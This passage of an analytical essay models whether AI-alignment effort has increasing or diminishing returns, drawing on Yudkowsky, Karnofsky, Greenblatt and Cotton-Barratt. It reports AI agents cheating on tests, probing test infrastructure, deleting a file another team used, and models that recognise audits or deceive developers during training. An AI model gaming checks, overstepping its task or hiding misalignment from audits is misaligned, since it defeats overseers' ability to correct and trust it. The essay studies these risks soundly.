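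The 2022 essay also implies that the chance of success stays near zero until effort reaches a high level, then rises almost vertically. Yudkowsky thinks practically all the difficulty lies in making the death of everyone less than certain, and that slightly more effort would then bring the risk below 5 per cent. He doubted that the field's budget could buy that much effort, and wrote that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. If even the whole budget is too small, concentrating it on one date works no better than splitting it. On his view, the strongest reason to favour one date over another is that a later arrival leaves more time for the problem to become solvable, which is also a reason to spend the money on delaying AI.

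### The case for partial measures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity has a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. In his view, the first dangerous AIs may be roughly as capable as humans, and fairly ordinary training might make most of them safe. Developers could improve the odds by training some AIs to report on others, attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and training on a model's internal states as well as its behaviour, even if none of these methods is reliable.

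If safe AIs greatly outnumber unsafe ones, people can use the safe ones for safety research, monitoring and computer security. Safety research would not have to keep pace with AI progress indefinitely, because one convincing demonstration of danger, or one alignment method that works at every scale, might be enough. Karnofsky compares the likely precautions to a bednet full of holes, which still lowers the chance of catching malaria.

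His *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security. He thinks progress on any of them would help. He observes that people who believe only a miracle can save humanity tend to value just two things, buying time and finding brilliant researchers. Because of their view of the success curve, they value a much narrower range of work than he does.

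Part of Karnofsky's optimism came from how companies trained their models in early 2023. Most of the training was text prediction, and very little was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so can reward it for cheating. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Getting safe human-level AI with little special effort now looks less likely.

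The larger disagreement is whether there will be a period when AI is capable enough to reveal the important problems but still weak enough for people to survive their mistakes. Karnofsky accepts that a sudden jump past human ability could eliminate this period, but he has seen no reason to put the chance of that above 50%. Yudkowsky thinks some of the worst problems will appear only after this period ends.

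### Audits and retries

In 2025 Anthropic described an approach that depends on such a period. The company would audit a model several times during development, using many methods in parallel. If the audits found signs of misalignment, developers would try to work out roughly what caused them, rewind the last stage of training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans.

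A simple calculation shows what imperfect audits could achieve. Suppose a training run produces a safe model with probability g, the audits catch an unsafe model with probability d, and they never reject a safe one. The developer repeats the process until a model passes. The chance that this model is safe is then

g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − d)).

Suppose also that each unit of effort halves the share of unsafe models that slip through. The table compares a developer whose training produces a safe model half the time with one whose training does so a tenth of the time.

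| Units of effort on audits | Chance of a safe model if half of runs are safe | Chance of a safe model if a tenth of runs are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% |
| 4 | 94% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |

Every unit of effort helps in both columns, even though no amount makes the audits complete, so on these assumptions partial work is valuable. Suppose a funder has four units to allocate between two equally likely arrival dates. If half of training runs are safe, putting two units on each date gives an 80 per cent chance of success, against 72 per cent for putting all four on one date. If only a tenth are safe, splitting gives 31 per cent and concentrating gives 37 per cent, because each unit in the right-hand column, up to the fourth, adds more than the one before. Someone can therefore think partial alignment is valuable and still have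 good reason to concentrate.

The weak assumption is that audits catch all unsafe models at the same rate. If some unsafe models recognise every audit and behave well until it ends, more auditing won't catch them, and each retry adds to the risk that the developer produces one.

### Adversarial search and bad luck

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two reasons for expecting the worst that researchers often confuse. One is that an intelligent system may be looking for a way past the safeguards. If ten clever people check the plans of a misaligned AI, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that all ten miss. Removing only some of its harmful options is therefore very little progress.

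The other possibility is that training produces bad systems by chance. The training algorithm adjusts a model to score better, not to be dangerous. The risk then depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might produce. If half of them are safe, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of getting a safe one, and a method that halves the share of dangerous models also halves the risk.

How much a partial defence helps against an AI that searches for gaps depends on how well the AI searches. Suppose a set of safeguards has ten gaps, and a misaligned AI independently finds each open gap with probability q. If m gaps are still open, the chance that it finds none is (1 − q)^m.

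| Gaps closed, out of ten | Safeguards hold if q = 1% | Safeguards hold if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 95% | 3% |
| 8 | 98% | 25% |
| 9 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Closing each gap adds about one percentage point against the weak searcher. Against the strong one, closing the first five gaps adds three points in total, and closing the last adds fifty. Yudkowsky's position is the limit as q approaches 1, where only closing the last gap matters. The same safeguards could therefore give steady returns with AIs of about human ability, but almost none with a superintelligence until every gap was closed.

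A disaster of this kind needs both a misaligned AI and a failure of the safeguards, so its probability is the chance that training produces a misaligned AI multiplied by the chance that the AI then gets past the safeguards. If a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard, partial safeguards would be useless, but partial improvements in training would still help, because halving the chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence would halve the risk.

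Yudkowsky thinks current methods would produce a misaligned superintelligence almost every time, so lowering the rate from 99.9 to 99 per cent would help very little. He also expects a capable model to be able to deceive its developers during training. It could then behave well to avoid correction, and the developers would already be facing an adversary.

In a recent small-scale experiment, a partial measure removed about three quarters of the cheating by AI models, even though the models found other routes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises, with and without instructions not to cheat, and audited 1,518 records of what they did. Without those instructions, the models cheated in 33 per cent of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned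 that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5 per cent. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more under instructions meant to stop them. These models were only trying to pass an exercise, however, and a system determined to escape control might search much harder for ways around a safeguard.

### Three claims about all-or-nothing

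The dispute is harder to follow because "all-or-nothing" can describe the outcome, the technical problem or the effect of effort.

If humanity either keeps control of its future or loses it, the outcome is all-or-nothing, but we can infer very little from this about the success curve. A driving test also has only two results, yet each extra lesson can slightly raise the chance of passing.

The technical problem is all-or-nothing if a system with one remaining flaw does no better than a system with a hundred. Even then, the chance of solving it may rise gradually with effort. A four-digit lock stays shut if only three digits are correct, but someone who tries 1,000 of the 10,000 codes has a 10 per cent chance of opening it, and someone who tries 2,000 has a 20 per cent chance. Alignment research may be similar if many ideas could be the one that works and nobody can tell which in advance.

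The argument for concentration works only if a small amount of extra effort takes the chance of success from near zero to near certainty. That requires a sharp technical threshold, a fairly good idea of where it lies, and little influence from luck or other people's decisions. These conditions can fail even if both the outcome and the technical problem are all-or-nothing. A plan may also need several separate things to go right. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* points out that one Google plan has at least eight such conditions. This can make returns to effort increase without any sharp jump in the chance of success.

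Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on how serious the response is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five situations by how much political will and time they provide for safety. He puts the risk at 7 per cent under Plan A, the most favourable. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company uses limited computing power to have the company's AIs do safety research and to prepare for handing the work over to them. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75 per cent.

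Expressed as chances of avoiding takeover, these figures range from 25 per cent with almost no effort to 93 per cent with a great deal. On Yudkowsky's curve, the lower figure would be close to zero. Greenblatt's is well above that, so he evidently does not think that survival requires a complete solution. The figures do not show whether returns to effort increase or diminish, because the five plans are not equal steps of effort and much of the difference between them comes from the decisions of governments and company leaders.

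They are also one person's judgement. Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest for AI forecasters. That is good evidence of skill at predicting AI progress over a year, but weaker evidence of skill at predicting takeovers, since nobody has been able to test a forecast of one.

### What cheating rates measure

Companies' current models already misbehave to varying degrees. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted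 a large file that another team was still using. The table combines results from Gray Swan's page and Faisal's report.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. Developers have evidently found ways to make cheating much rarer without solving alignment, which is the sort of progress Karnofsky expected. Newer models do not always behave better, however. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's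 AI Security Institute, found that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Whether a low failure rate is reassuring depends on how much harm a single failure does. At 0.8 per cent, an agent cheats about once in 125 runs, and over a thousand runs it is almost certain to cheat at least once. If each failure deletes a file, cutting the rate from 62.8 to 0.8 per cent prevents nearly 99 per cent of the damage. If one failure could be fatal, the same cut would only postpone the disaster. A company can easily use an AI for millions of tasks, and at that scale even a very low rate would not be enough. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder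 to detect.

The rate of cheating also depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of teammates who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A model that looks safe when tested by itself could behave much worse in a large team. AISI treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some of it.

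Even an accurate rate would not settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs might have mostly good aims and occasional lapses, or it might be willing to turn on its developers if it expected to win, an opportunity that ordinary office tasks never give it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI has no real option to overpower its creators until it has become dangerous. The tests support the view that developers can gradually improve behaviour in situations they can repeat, but they provide much less evidence about a situation that nobody can rehearse.

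### Whether a near miss could be worse

Some people who study the risk of extreme suffering fear that partial alignment could do harm, whereas the argument for a complete solution assumes that it is useless at worst. An AI with no interest in people would probably kill them for their resources, but one that had learned most of what people value, with one serious error, might want people to exist and keep enormous numbers of them alive in misery. A common comparison is to chickens, billions of which live in cages because humans take far more interest in them than in most wild birds.

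If this fear is right, the value of effort may fall before it rises. Give extinction a value of 0, a good future a value of 1 and a near miss a value of −k. Suppose that half-finished work gives a 20 per cent chance of a good future and a 5 per cent chance of a near miss. Its expected value is 0.2 − 0.05k, which is negative if a near miss is more than four times as bad as a good future is good. At k = 10 the value is −0.3, and doing nothing would be better. If finished work gives a 75 per cent chance of a good future and a 1 per cent chance of a near miss, its value at the same k is 0.65. A funder who accepts these invented figures should complete the work for one arrival date and do none for the other. A cautious funder would have still more reason to do so, because caution matters once there is an outcome worse than failure.

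One reply is that the error would have to spoil what makes life worth living while preserving the AI's interest in living people, and most errors would probably destroy both. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an error is, though, and even a small probability could matter if the suffering were vast enough.

Developers can also choose a target that makes this error less likely. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want from a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks teaching an AI all of human values on the first try is hopeless. He thinks corrigibility is very hard too, but a failed attempt at it need not leave the AI with a distorted ideal of human life. Much other partial work doesn't change the AI's values. Better monitoring, for instance, gives developers a chance to stop either a nearly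 aligned model or an indifferent one.

Partial success at alignment could make a disaster more likely if training removed the visible signs of misalignment but left the cause. Developers might refuse to release a model that lied and cheated openly, but they would probably trust one that behaved well in every test and give it more power. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass without improving its behaviour elsewhere. This helps much less against a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

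## All-or-nothing problems of unknown difficulty

Suppose alignment has a sharp threshold, so that effort achieves nothing until it reaches some amount D, which is enough to solve the problem completely. The argument for concentration then implies that funders should concentrate their effort on an arrival date for which they can reach D. They can do this only if they know roughly how large D is, and even well-informed people such as Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree enormously about that.

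### How ignorance smooths a step

Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the consequences of this kind of ignorance in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. A charity that wants to give every child a laptop can estimate the cost fairly well, because the work is one known task repeated many times. Nobody can do the same for fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture or a precise description of human values, where even the order of magnitude is in doubt. For these problems Cotton-Barratt assumes that D is fixed but unknown. The chance that x units of effort will be enough is then the chance that D is no larger than x:

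F(x) = P(D ≤ x).

Statisticians call this the cumulative distribution function of D. If a funder is sure that D is 80, the success curve is a step at 80. If the funder thinks D is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the curve is a straight line, as it was for the four-digit lock.

Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of D might give equal probability to every doubling of effort within some range. This is a log-uniform belief. If the range runs from a to b, then

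F(x) = ln(x/a)/ln(b/a), with slope F′(x) = 1/(x ln(b/a)).

The marginal return is proportional to 1/x, as in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 comparison of early and late AI, but here it comes entirely from not knowing where the threshold is. A funder can therefore believe that a half-solved alignment problem is worthless and still face diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt expects beliefs about the threshold to form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. He uses a flat, log-uniform distribution instead because it is easy to work with and, in his example, stays within about a factor of two of the hump over the central range.

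If a funder with 100 units is the only contributor and thinks D is log-uniform between 10 and 1,000 in both scenarios, the best split divides the money in proportion to the scenarios' probabilities.

| Chance of early arrival | Chance of success from the proportional split | Chance of success from putting everything on early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.349 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.354 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.367 | 0.35 |
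| 80% | 0.391 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.429 | 0.45 |

Concentrating on one date is the better choice when that date's probability is above about 76 per cent, because the first 10 units spent on any date achieve nothing. An 80/20 split would give late arrival 20 units, and half of them would be needed just to reach the bottom of the range of possible difficulty.

Because of the same flat stretch, the curve's break-even scale is about 27 units (the minimum of 10 multiplied by e), where the chance of success is 22 per cent. A funder with less than 40 units should choose one date even if both are equally likely. But if other people have already supplied 10 units in each scenario, their work has covered the flat stretch, and the funder's returns diminish from the first unit.

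### Known minimums and known slow methods

Cotton-Barratt gives two exceptions. One is a task of unknown difficulty that also requires a predictable amount of routine work, so success costs at least as much as that work. If every solution in the example above also needs 20 units of routine work, a funder who splits the budget has to pay for that work twice. With 60/40 beliefs, the best split now gives a 0.243 chance of success, while putting everything on early arrival gives 0.271. A modest fixed cost is therefore enough to make concentrating better than splitting.

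In the other case, people know a slow method that is certain to work, but don't know whether a quicker one exists. Suppose the slow method costs 100 units, and the funder's beliefs about anything cheaper are the same as before. Putting everything on early arrival now succeeds whenever AI arrives early, which has a probability of 0.60, while the 60/40 split still has a 0.354 chance of success. Concentrating does better than before because problems that would have cost between 100 and 1,000 units now cost 100, which the funder can just afford on one date.

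Covid vaccines are a real case of a known minimum level of spending. Nobody had spent anything on them when the disease appeared, but it was obvious that doubling spending from $100 billion would noticeably raise the chance of vaccinating billions of people, while doubling it from $1 million would not. A commenter on Kwa (2022), *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gave this example and argued that one should assume logarithmic returns only while one knows little about a problem's structure. The commenter added that early spending can still be worthwhile if it attracts later spending.

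Kwa's essay adds the case in which nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs did not work on time travel or antigravity for this reason, even though a solution would have been valuable. Another commenter recalled that MIRI had described the core of alignment in similar terms. If MIRI was right, finding somewhere to start might take a great deal of effort, and the flat stretch could be long.

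For alignment, the exception for a known slow method is harder to apply, because nobody has a method that is certain to work, however much is spent. The exception for a known minimum is more plausible, because a project may have to pay for computing power and for people who understand the latest models before it learns anything. But these costs are probably small compared with the range of possible values of D, and other funders have already paid many of them for today's kind of AI.

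A field made up of many separate problems can have smooth returns even if people know exactly how much effort each one needs. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with 100 equally valuable problems, the easiest needing 1 unit of effort and each of the others 5 per cent more than the last. If researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems, they solve 16 of them with 200 units, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. Returns diminish, though a little more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. The logarithmic approximation is worst near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails if one problem is worth far more than the rest. It also assumes that each solution has value by itself, which would be false if alignment were a single all-or-nothing problem.

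### How much uncertainty is enough

The log-uniform belief has hard edges, and the case for concentration in the example depended on one of them. A log-normal belief, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, has none. It has a median M and a spread s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of D. A spread of one order of magnitude is s = ln 10, or about 2.3. The success curve is

F(x) = Φ(z), where z = ln(x/M)/s

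and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Its slope is φ(z)/(sx), where φ is the height of the bell curve. As x rises towards the median, φ(z) grows because D is more likely to be nearby, but dividing by x pulls the slope down. Differentiating again shows which effect is stronger:

F″(x) = −φ(z)(z + s)/(s²x²).

This is positive only while z is below −s, so returns increase only while the chance of success is below Φ(−s). The test does not depend on the median, so a funder can apply it without knowing how hard the problem typically is. At the break-even scale, the slope equals the average return, so φ(z) = sΦ(z).

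| Spread s | Width of the 80% interval for D | Returns increase while the chance of success is below | Chance of success at break-even scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2,200-fold | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2.3 | 370-fold | 1% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | 12% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | 16% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | 31% | 70% |

The top row is close to Cotton-Barratt's standard of ignorance. He meant problems where no tenfold range of difficulty contains more than 30 per cent of the probability, and a log-normal belief meets that condition when s is about 3. The range from 10 to 1,000 doesn't meet it, since each tenfold step contains half the probability. Increasing returns are practically irrelevant for people that ignorant, but they matter for someone whose 80 per cent interval runs from 30 units to 400.

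The spread alone can determine the best allocation. Suppose the two dates are equally likely, the median difficulty is 100 units in each, the budget is also 100 units and nobody else contributes. Putting everything on one date gives a 25 per cent chance of success whatever the spread. An even split gives 38 per cent if s is 2.3, 24 per cent if s is 1, and 8 per cent if s is 0.5. So a funder who can estimate D to within about a factor of two should concentrate, and one who is unsure of its order of magnitude should split. At a spread of 1, both choices give nearly the same chance of success.

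Alignment may also need no effort, or be impossible to solve with any amount of effort. Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of avoiding takeover with almost no effort might come entirely from worlds where ordinary training happens to produce safe AI. If so, and if the spread for the other worlds is 1, returns increase until the overall chance of success reaches 37 per cent instead of 16, so a fairly high chance of success doesn't rule out increasing returns. If instead there is an even chance that the problem is insoluble, every figure in the last two columns halves.

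Disagreement between experts doesn't always produce a distribution of difficulty with a single peak. Cotton-Barratt expected a single peak unless people had distinct ideas of how the task would be done, and with alignment they do. Suppose a funder gives even odds to an optimist's theory, in which D, the effort needed for success, is 10, and a pessimist's, in which D is 80. The two possible arrival dates are equally likely and the budget is 100. Putting everything on one date gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and so does an even split. Giving one date 80 units and the other 20 gives 75 per cent, because that is enough to solve the easy version of the problem on both dates and the hard version on one. A funder unsure which of two such theories is right may do best with an uneven split.

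There is little evidence on the right value of s. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) uses 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The best log-normal fit to the time between statement and proof had a spread of 1.2. With that spread, returns would increase until the chance of success reached 12 per cent. But an exponential distribution, in which an open conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of proof each year, fitted at least as well, and under it returns to steady effort diminish from the start. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data to distinguish the two distributions, and they suspected that the list was missing many conjectures that had been proved within a few decades.

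Their figure also measures the spread in years across many problems, whereas a funder needs the spread in effort for one problem. The number of mathematicians grew by about 2 per cent a year over the period, so a conjecture that stood for two centuries received far more work per year near the end than at the beginning. This suggests a wider spread in effort than in years. Alignment is also less well defined than a conjecture, which is another reason to put s above 1.2.

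### Whether early arrival is hopeless

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher about a year into a faculty job at Cambridge, started a brief exchange on this point with a post comparing academia and industry. He thought it was a mistake to work only on the timelines that seem most likely. Humanity might be doomed if AI arrived soon, in which case work aimed at somewhat longer timelines would achieve more. He added that because many people were making this mistake, short timelines might be less neglected than they looked.

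One commenter thought the argument supported the opposite conclusion. If the field kept growing at its recent pace, a world with twenty years to prepare might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as one with five years, so a unit of work would matter far more in the five-year world. The commenter argued that the problem's difficulty could outweigh this only if one knew almost exactly which order of magnitude of effort was enough, or put the default chance of success far below 1 per cent. Otherwise, with a log-normal belief about the effort needed, returns would diminish overall. The commenter's best guess was that work becomes about ten times less valuable with each decade of delay, because competing effort cuts its value twentyfold while better odds double it. Another participant guessed three to five times per decade, but did not think ten was crazy.

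The commenter overstated the case about where returns increase. The 1 per cent figure is exactly right if the spread is one order of magnitude. But someone who gives early arrival a 5 per cent chance of success has increasing returns there as long as their 80 per cent interval for D is narrower than about 70-fold, and a person with an interval close to that wide is still far from certain about D's order of magnitude.

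Increasing returns at the early date would still not be enough to support Krueger. What matters for the next unit of effort is its return on each date. Suppose the two dates are equally likely, D follows the same log-normal belief in both, and total effort in the late scenario is R times as large. The late scenario then has the higher marginal return only if, for early arrival,

z < −(s + ln R/(2s)).

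The right-hand side is at most −√(2 ln R). So whatever the spread, the chance of success in the early scenario must be below 0.7 per cent with the commenter's R of 20 per decade, and below 0.01 per cent with an R of 1,000. The next table shows how many times as valuable a unit of early work is when R is 20.

| Chance of success if AI arrives early | Spread of 2.3 | Spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | 38 |
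| 1% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The commenter's tenfold figure corresponds to a spread of 2.3, with a 12 per cent chance of success in the early scenario and a 55 per cent chance in the late one, which are reasonable beliefs. The right-hand column contains a 38 because, with a narrower spread, twenty times the effort raises a 10 per cent chance to 96 per cent, so more effort would add little in the late scenario.

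For a large funder, increasing returns at the early date strengthen the case for working on it. In the 1 per cent row with a spread of 1, a single unit of effort does 1.7 times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. A grant big enough to multiply early effort by five would raise the chance of success by about 23 percentage points in the early scenario and 5 in the late one, a ratio above four. The first units add little themselves, but they bring total effort closer to the threshold, so later units add more. Krueger's conclusion therefore holds only if the early scenario is close to hopeless even after the grant.

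Krueger could make better replies than the appeal to increasing returns. One is that some work may take years however much money is spent on it, because each experiment depends on the last. If every solution needs fifteen years of such work, no budget could produce one in time for an early arrival. Another is that the commenter treated the growth of late effort as fixed, while conceding that very effective field-building could overcome the twentyfold loss. The essay *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of Forethought's research note, points out that direct work for short timelines also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI arrives late. But it adds that some long-timeline strategies lose value if people put them off.

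### Difficulty that depends on the date

The calculations so far assume that D has the same distribution whenever AI arrives. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. The safety tax is the amount people must invest in safety to stay safe, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to change as AI grows more capable. The tax would be low for systems about as smart as humans, because they would struggle to build an independent base of power and the companies running them would still have the advantage. He expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, then fall as researchers, by then mostly AIs, work out a general theory of how to supervise smarter systems.

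The tax peaks in the middle partly because AI may automate different kinds of research at different speeds. Progress in capabilities is easier to score than progress in safety, so AIs could take over capabilities research sooner, and safety researchers would then have to keep up with much faster development. If AIs became good at safety research first, the tax would fall instead. Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. He also expects the tax to fall later, which assumes that strong AI will reason well about questions nobody can test directly. In a discussion of the essay, Will Aldred gave only a 30 to 40 per cent chance that a superintelligence would avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes without special effort by its developers.

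On this account, D depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly it passes through the dangerous middle stage, and only indirectly on when it arrives. If AI arrives late, the problem could be easier because researchers will have better tools, or harder because AI will use a design that nobody has studied. If a future safety team can hand most of its work to trustworthy AIs, the same money will also buy much more effort than it does now.

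On a log-uniform curve, doubling every possible value of D lowers the chance of success for each amount of effort but leaves the slope at 1/(x ln(b/a)) within the range. The best split between two dates of unequal difficulty should therefore be the same as before, provided both grants exceed their problems' minimum difficulty. But a higher minimum can make splitting worse than concentrating. For the funder with 100 units and 60/40 beliefs, if the late problem is twice as hard, with D between 20 and 2,000, the 60/40 split gives a 0.294 chance of success and putting everything on early arrival gives 0.300. If the late problem were ten times as hard, even the full 100 units could not solve it.

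Uncertainty about D may also be smaller for 2027 than for 2045, because researchers can already study the methods likely to produce AI by 2027 but not those of 2045. As a funder adds effort, the chance of success might then jump almost all at once for the early date but rise gradually for the late one.

Suppose the early threshold is known to be 80 units, while late difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 1,000. If early and late arrival are equally likely, a funder with 100 units should put 80 on early arrival and 20 on late arrival, for a 0.575 chance of success. This split is best as long as the probability of early arrival is above about 26 per cent. Below that, the funder should put everything on late arrival. If the early threshold is 120 units instead, the funder should spend nothing on early arrival, however likely it is, because the threshold exceeds the budget.

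### What failed attempts teach

People have worked on alignment for years without solving it, so the effort required, D, must be larger than the effort they have spent, assuming they would have recognised a solution. In 2022, a commenter on Kwa's essay estimated that twenty researchers working twenty hours a week for five years had put in about 100,000 hours without reaching consensus. Others in the discussion took long, unsuccessful effort as evidence that a problem is intractable.

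Under the log-uniform belief, failure raises the chance that the next stretch of effort will succeed. With D between 10 and 1,000, the threshold has a 15 per cent chance of lying between 100 and 200 units. After 100 units have failed, the chance that another 100 will succeed is 30 per cent, because failure has ruled out the values below 100, which held half the probability, while the upper limit stays at 1,000. The 30 per cent figure assumes that a solution certainly exists. If the funder began with an even chance that the problem was insoluble, that chance rises to two in three after 100 units have failed, and the next 100 have only a 10 per cent chance of success.

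Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto belief, in which D has no upper limit. It follows from having no idea of the scale of a problem and then learning that z units were not enough. The chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where α controls how quickly large difficulties become unlikely. Each doubling of effort succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), however many have already failed. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022), a paper on how long to let computer algorithms run, derives the Pareto as the belief that assumes least beyond a minimum and how many orders of magnitude D is expected to exceed it by, which gives a way to choose α. If D is expected to exceed past effort by one order of magnitude, α is about 0.43 and the next doubling has a 26 per cent chance of success.

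A Pareto belief also removes the flat stretch that favoured concentration, as long as past work counts in both scenarios. Its density is highest at the effort already spent, so returns diminish from the next unit onwards. Suppose 50 units of past work apply to both dates, α is 1, and a funder with 100 more units thinks early arrival is 60 per cent likely and late arrival 40 per cent. Spending about 60 units on early arrival and 40 on late gives a 0.505 chance of success, while spending all 100 on early arrival gives 0.40. Late arrival should get nothing only if the chance of early arrival is above 90 per cent.

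It is usually unclear whether a failure came from a hard problem or a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who faces this uncertainty. The solver spends resources thinking up approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed, and divides effort among them. A valid approach produces a breakthrough at random, at a constant rate that is higher if the problem is easy, while a flawed one never does. Because success is partly luck, returns on effort in any one approach diminish from the start.

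If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. If the solver doesn't know, failure on the second approach makes the problem seem harder. The first approach then seems less likely to be flawed, because a valid approach to a hard problem could easily have failed so far. The solver therefore returns to it, and puts more effort into the existing approaches before trying each new one. Wu proves that if hard problems are still soluble, the solver never stops trying new approaches. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops.

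Failure on a single approach is weak evidence about a problem's difficulty. In one of Wu's examples, the solver starts with even odds that the problem is hard, and each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid. By the time the solver leaves the first approach, the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60 per cent. If the solver stayed with that approach for about three times as long and still failed, the chance would fall back to 53 per cent, because the approach would by then almost certainly be flawed, and a flawed approach fails equally often on easy and hard problems. If the solver instead tried ten approaches, each for the original length of time, and all of them failed, the chance would rise to 98 per cent.

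By this reasoning, the 100,000 hours are weak evidence that alignment is hard if researchers spent most of them on a few ideas, and much stronger evidence if they tried many independent ones. A funder who gives up on early arrival because one large research programme failed may be making a mistake, since the programme could have failed because its approach was bad rather than because the problem was too hard to solve in time. If many different programmes fail, the funder should also raise the estimate of D for late arrival, to the extent that the problem is the same at both dates.

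## Joint requirements and critical mass as sources of increasing returns

Uncertainty about how hard a problem is tends to turn a sharp threshold into a curve with mostly diminishing returns. Even if no single problem has a sharp threshold, returns can still increase at first when a good outcome requires solving several problems (a joint requirement) or when a team, field or coalition achieves little below a certain size (its critical mass).

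### Several problems at once

The philosopher William MacAskill and the former cryptography researcher Wei Dai debated whether each extra year of a pause in AI development is worth more or less than the year before. MacAskill wanted more people to work on dangers other than an AI takeover, such as manipulation by AI and the concentration of power. Wei Dai thought that people probably couldn't reduce all of these dangers to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, protecting the welfare of AIs may depend on understanding consciousness.

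To show how later years could be worth more, Wei Dai wrote the chance of solving one problem as

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

Suppose f(x) is the chance that people solve one problem given a pause of x years. The chance is 50 per cent with no pause, and the chance of failure halves with every ten years of pause. If the future goes well only when people solve four such problems, and the problems are independent, the chance of success is f(x)⁴.

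| Length of pause | One problem | Added by last ten years | Four problems | Added by last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | – | 6% | – |
| 10 years | 75% | 25 points | 32% | 25 points |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 59% | 27 points |
| 30 years | 93.8% | 6.3 points | 77% | 19 points |

When success depends on solving one problem, returns diminish from the start. With four problems that must all be solved, the first five years of work add 11 percentage points to the chance of success and the next five add 14. Returns increase until year 10, when each problem still has a one in four chance of being unsolved.

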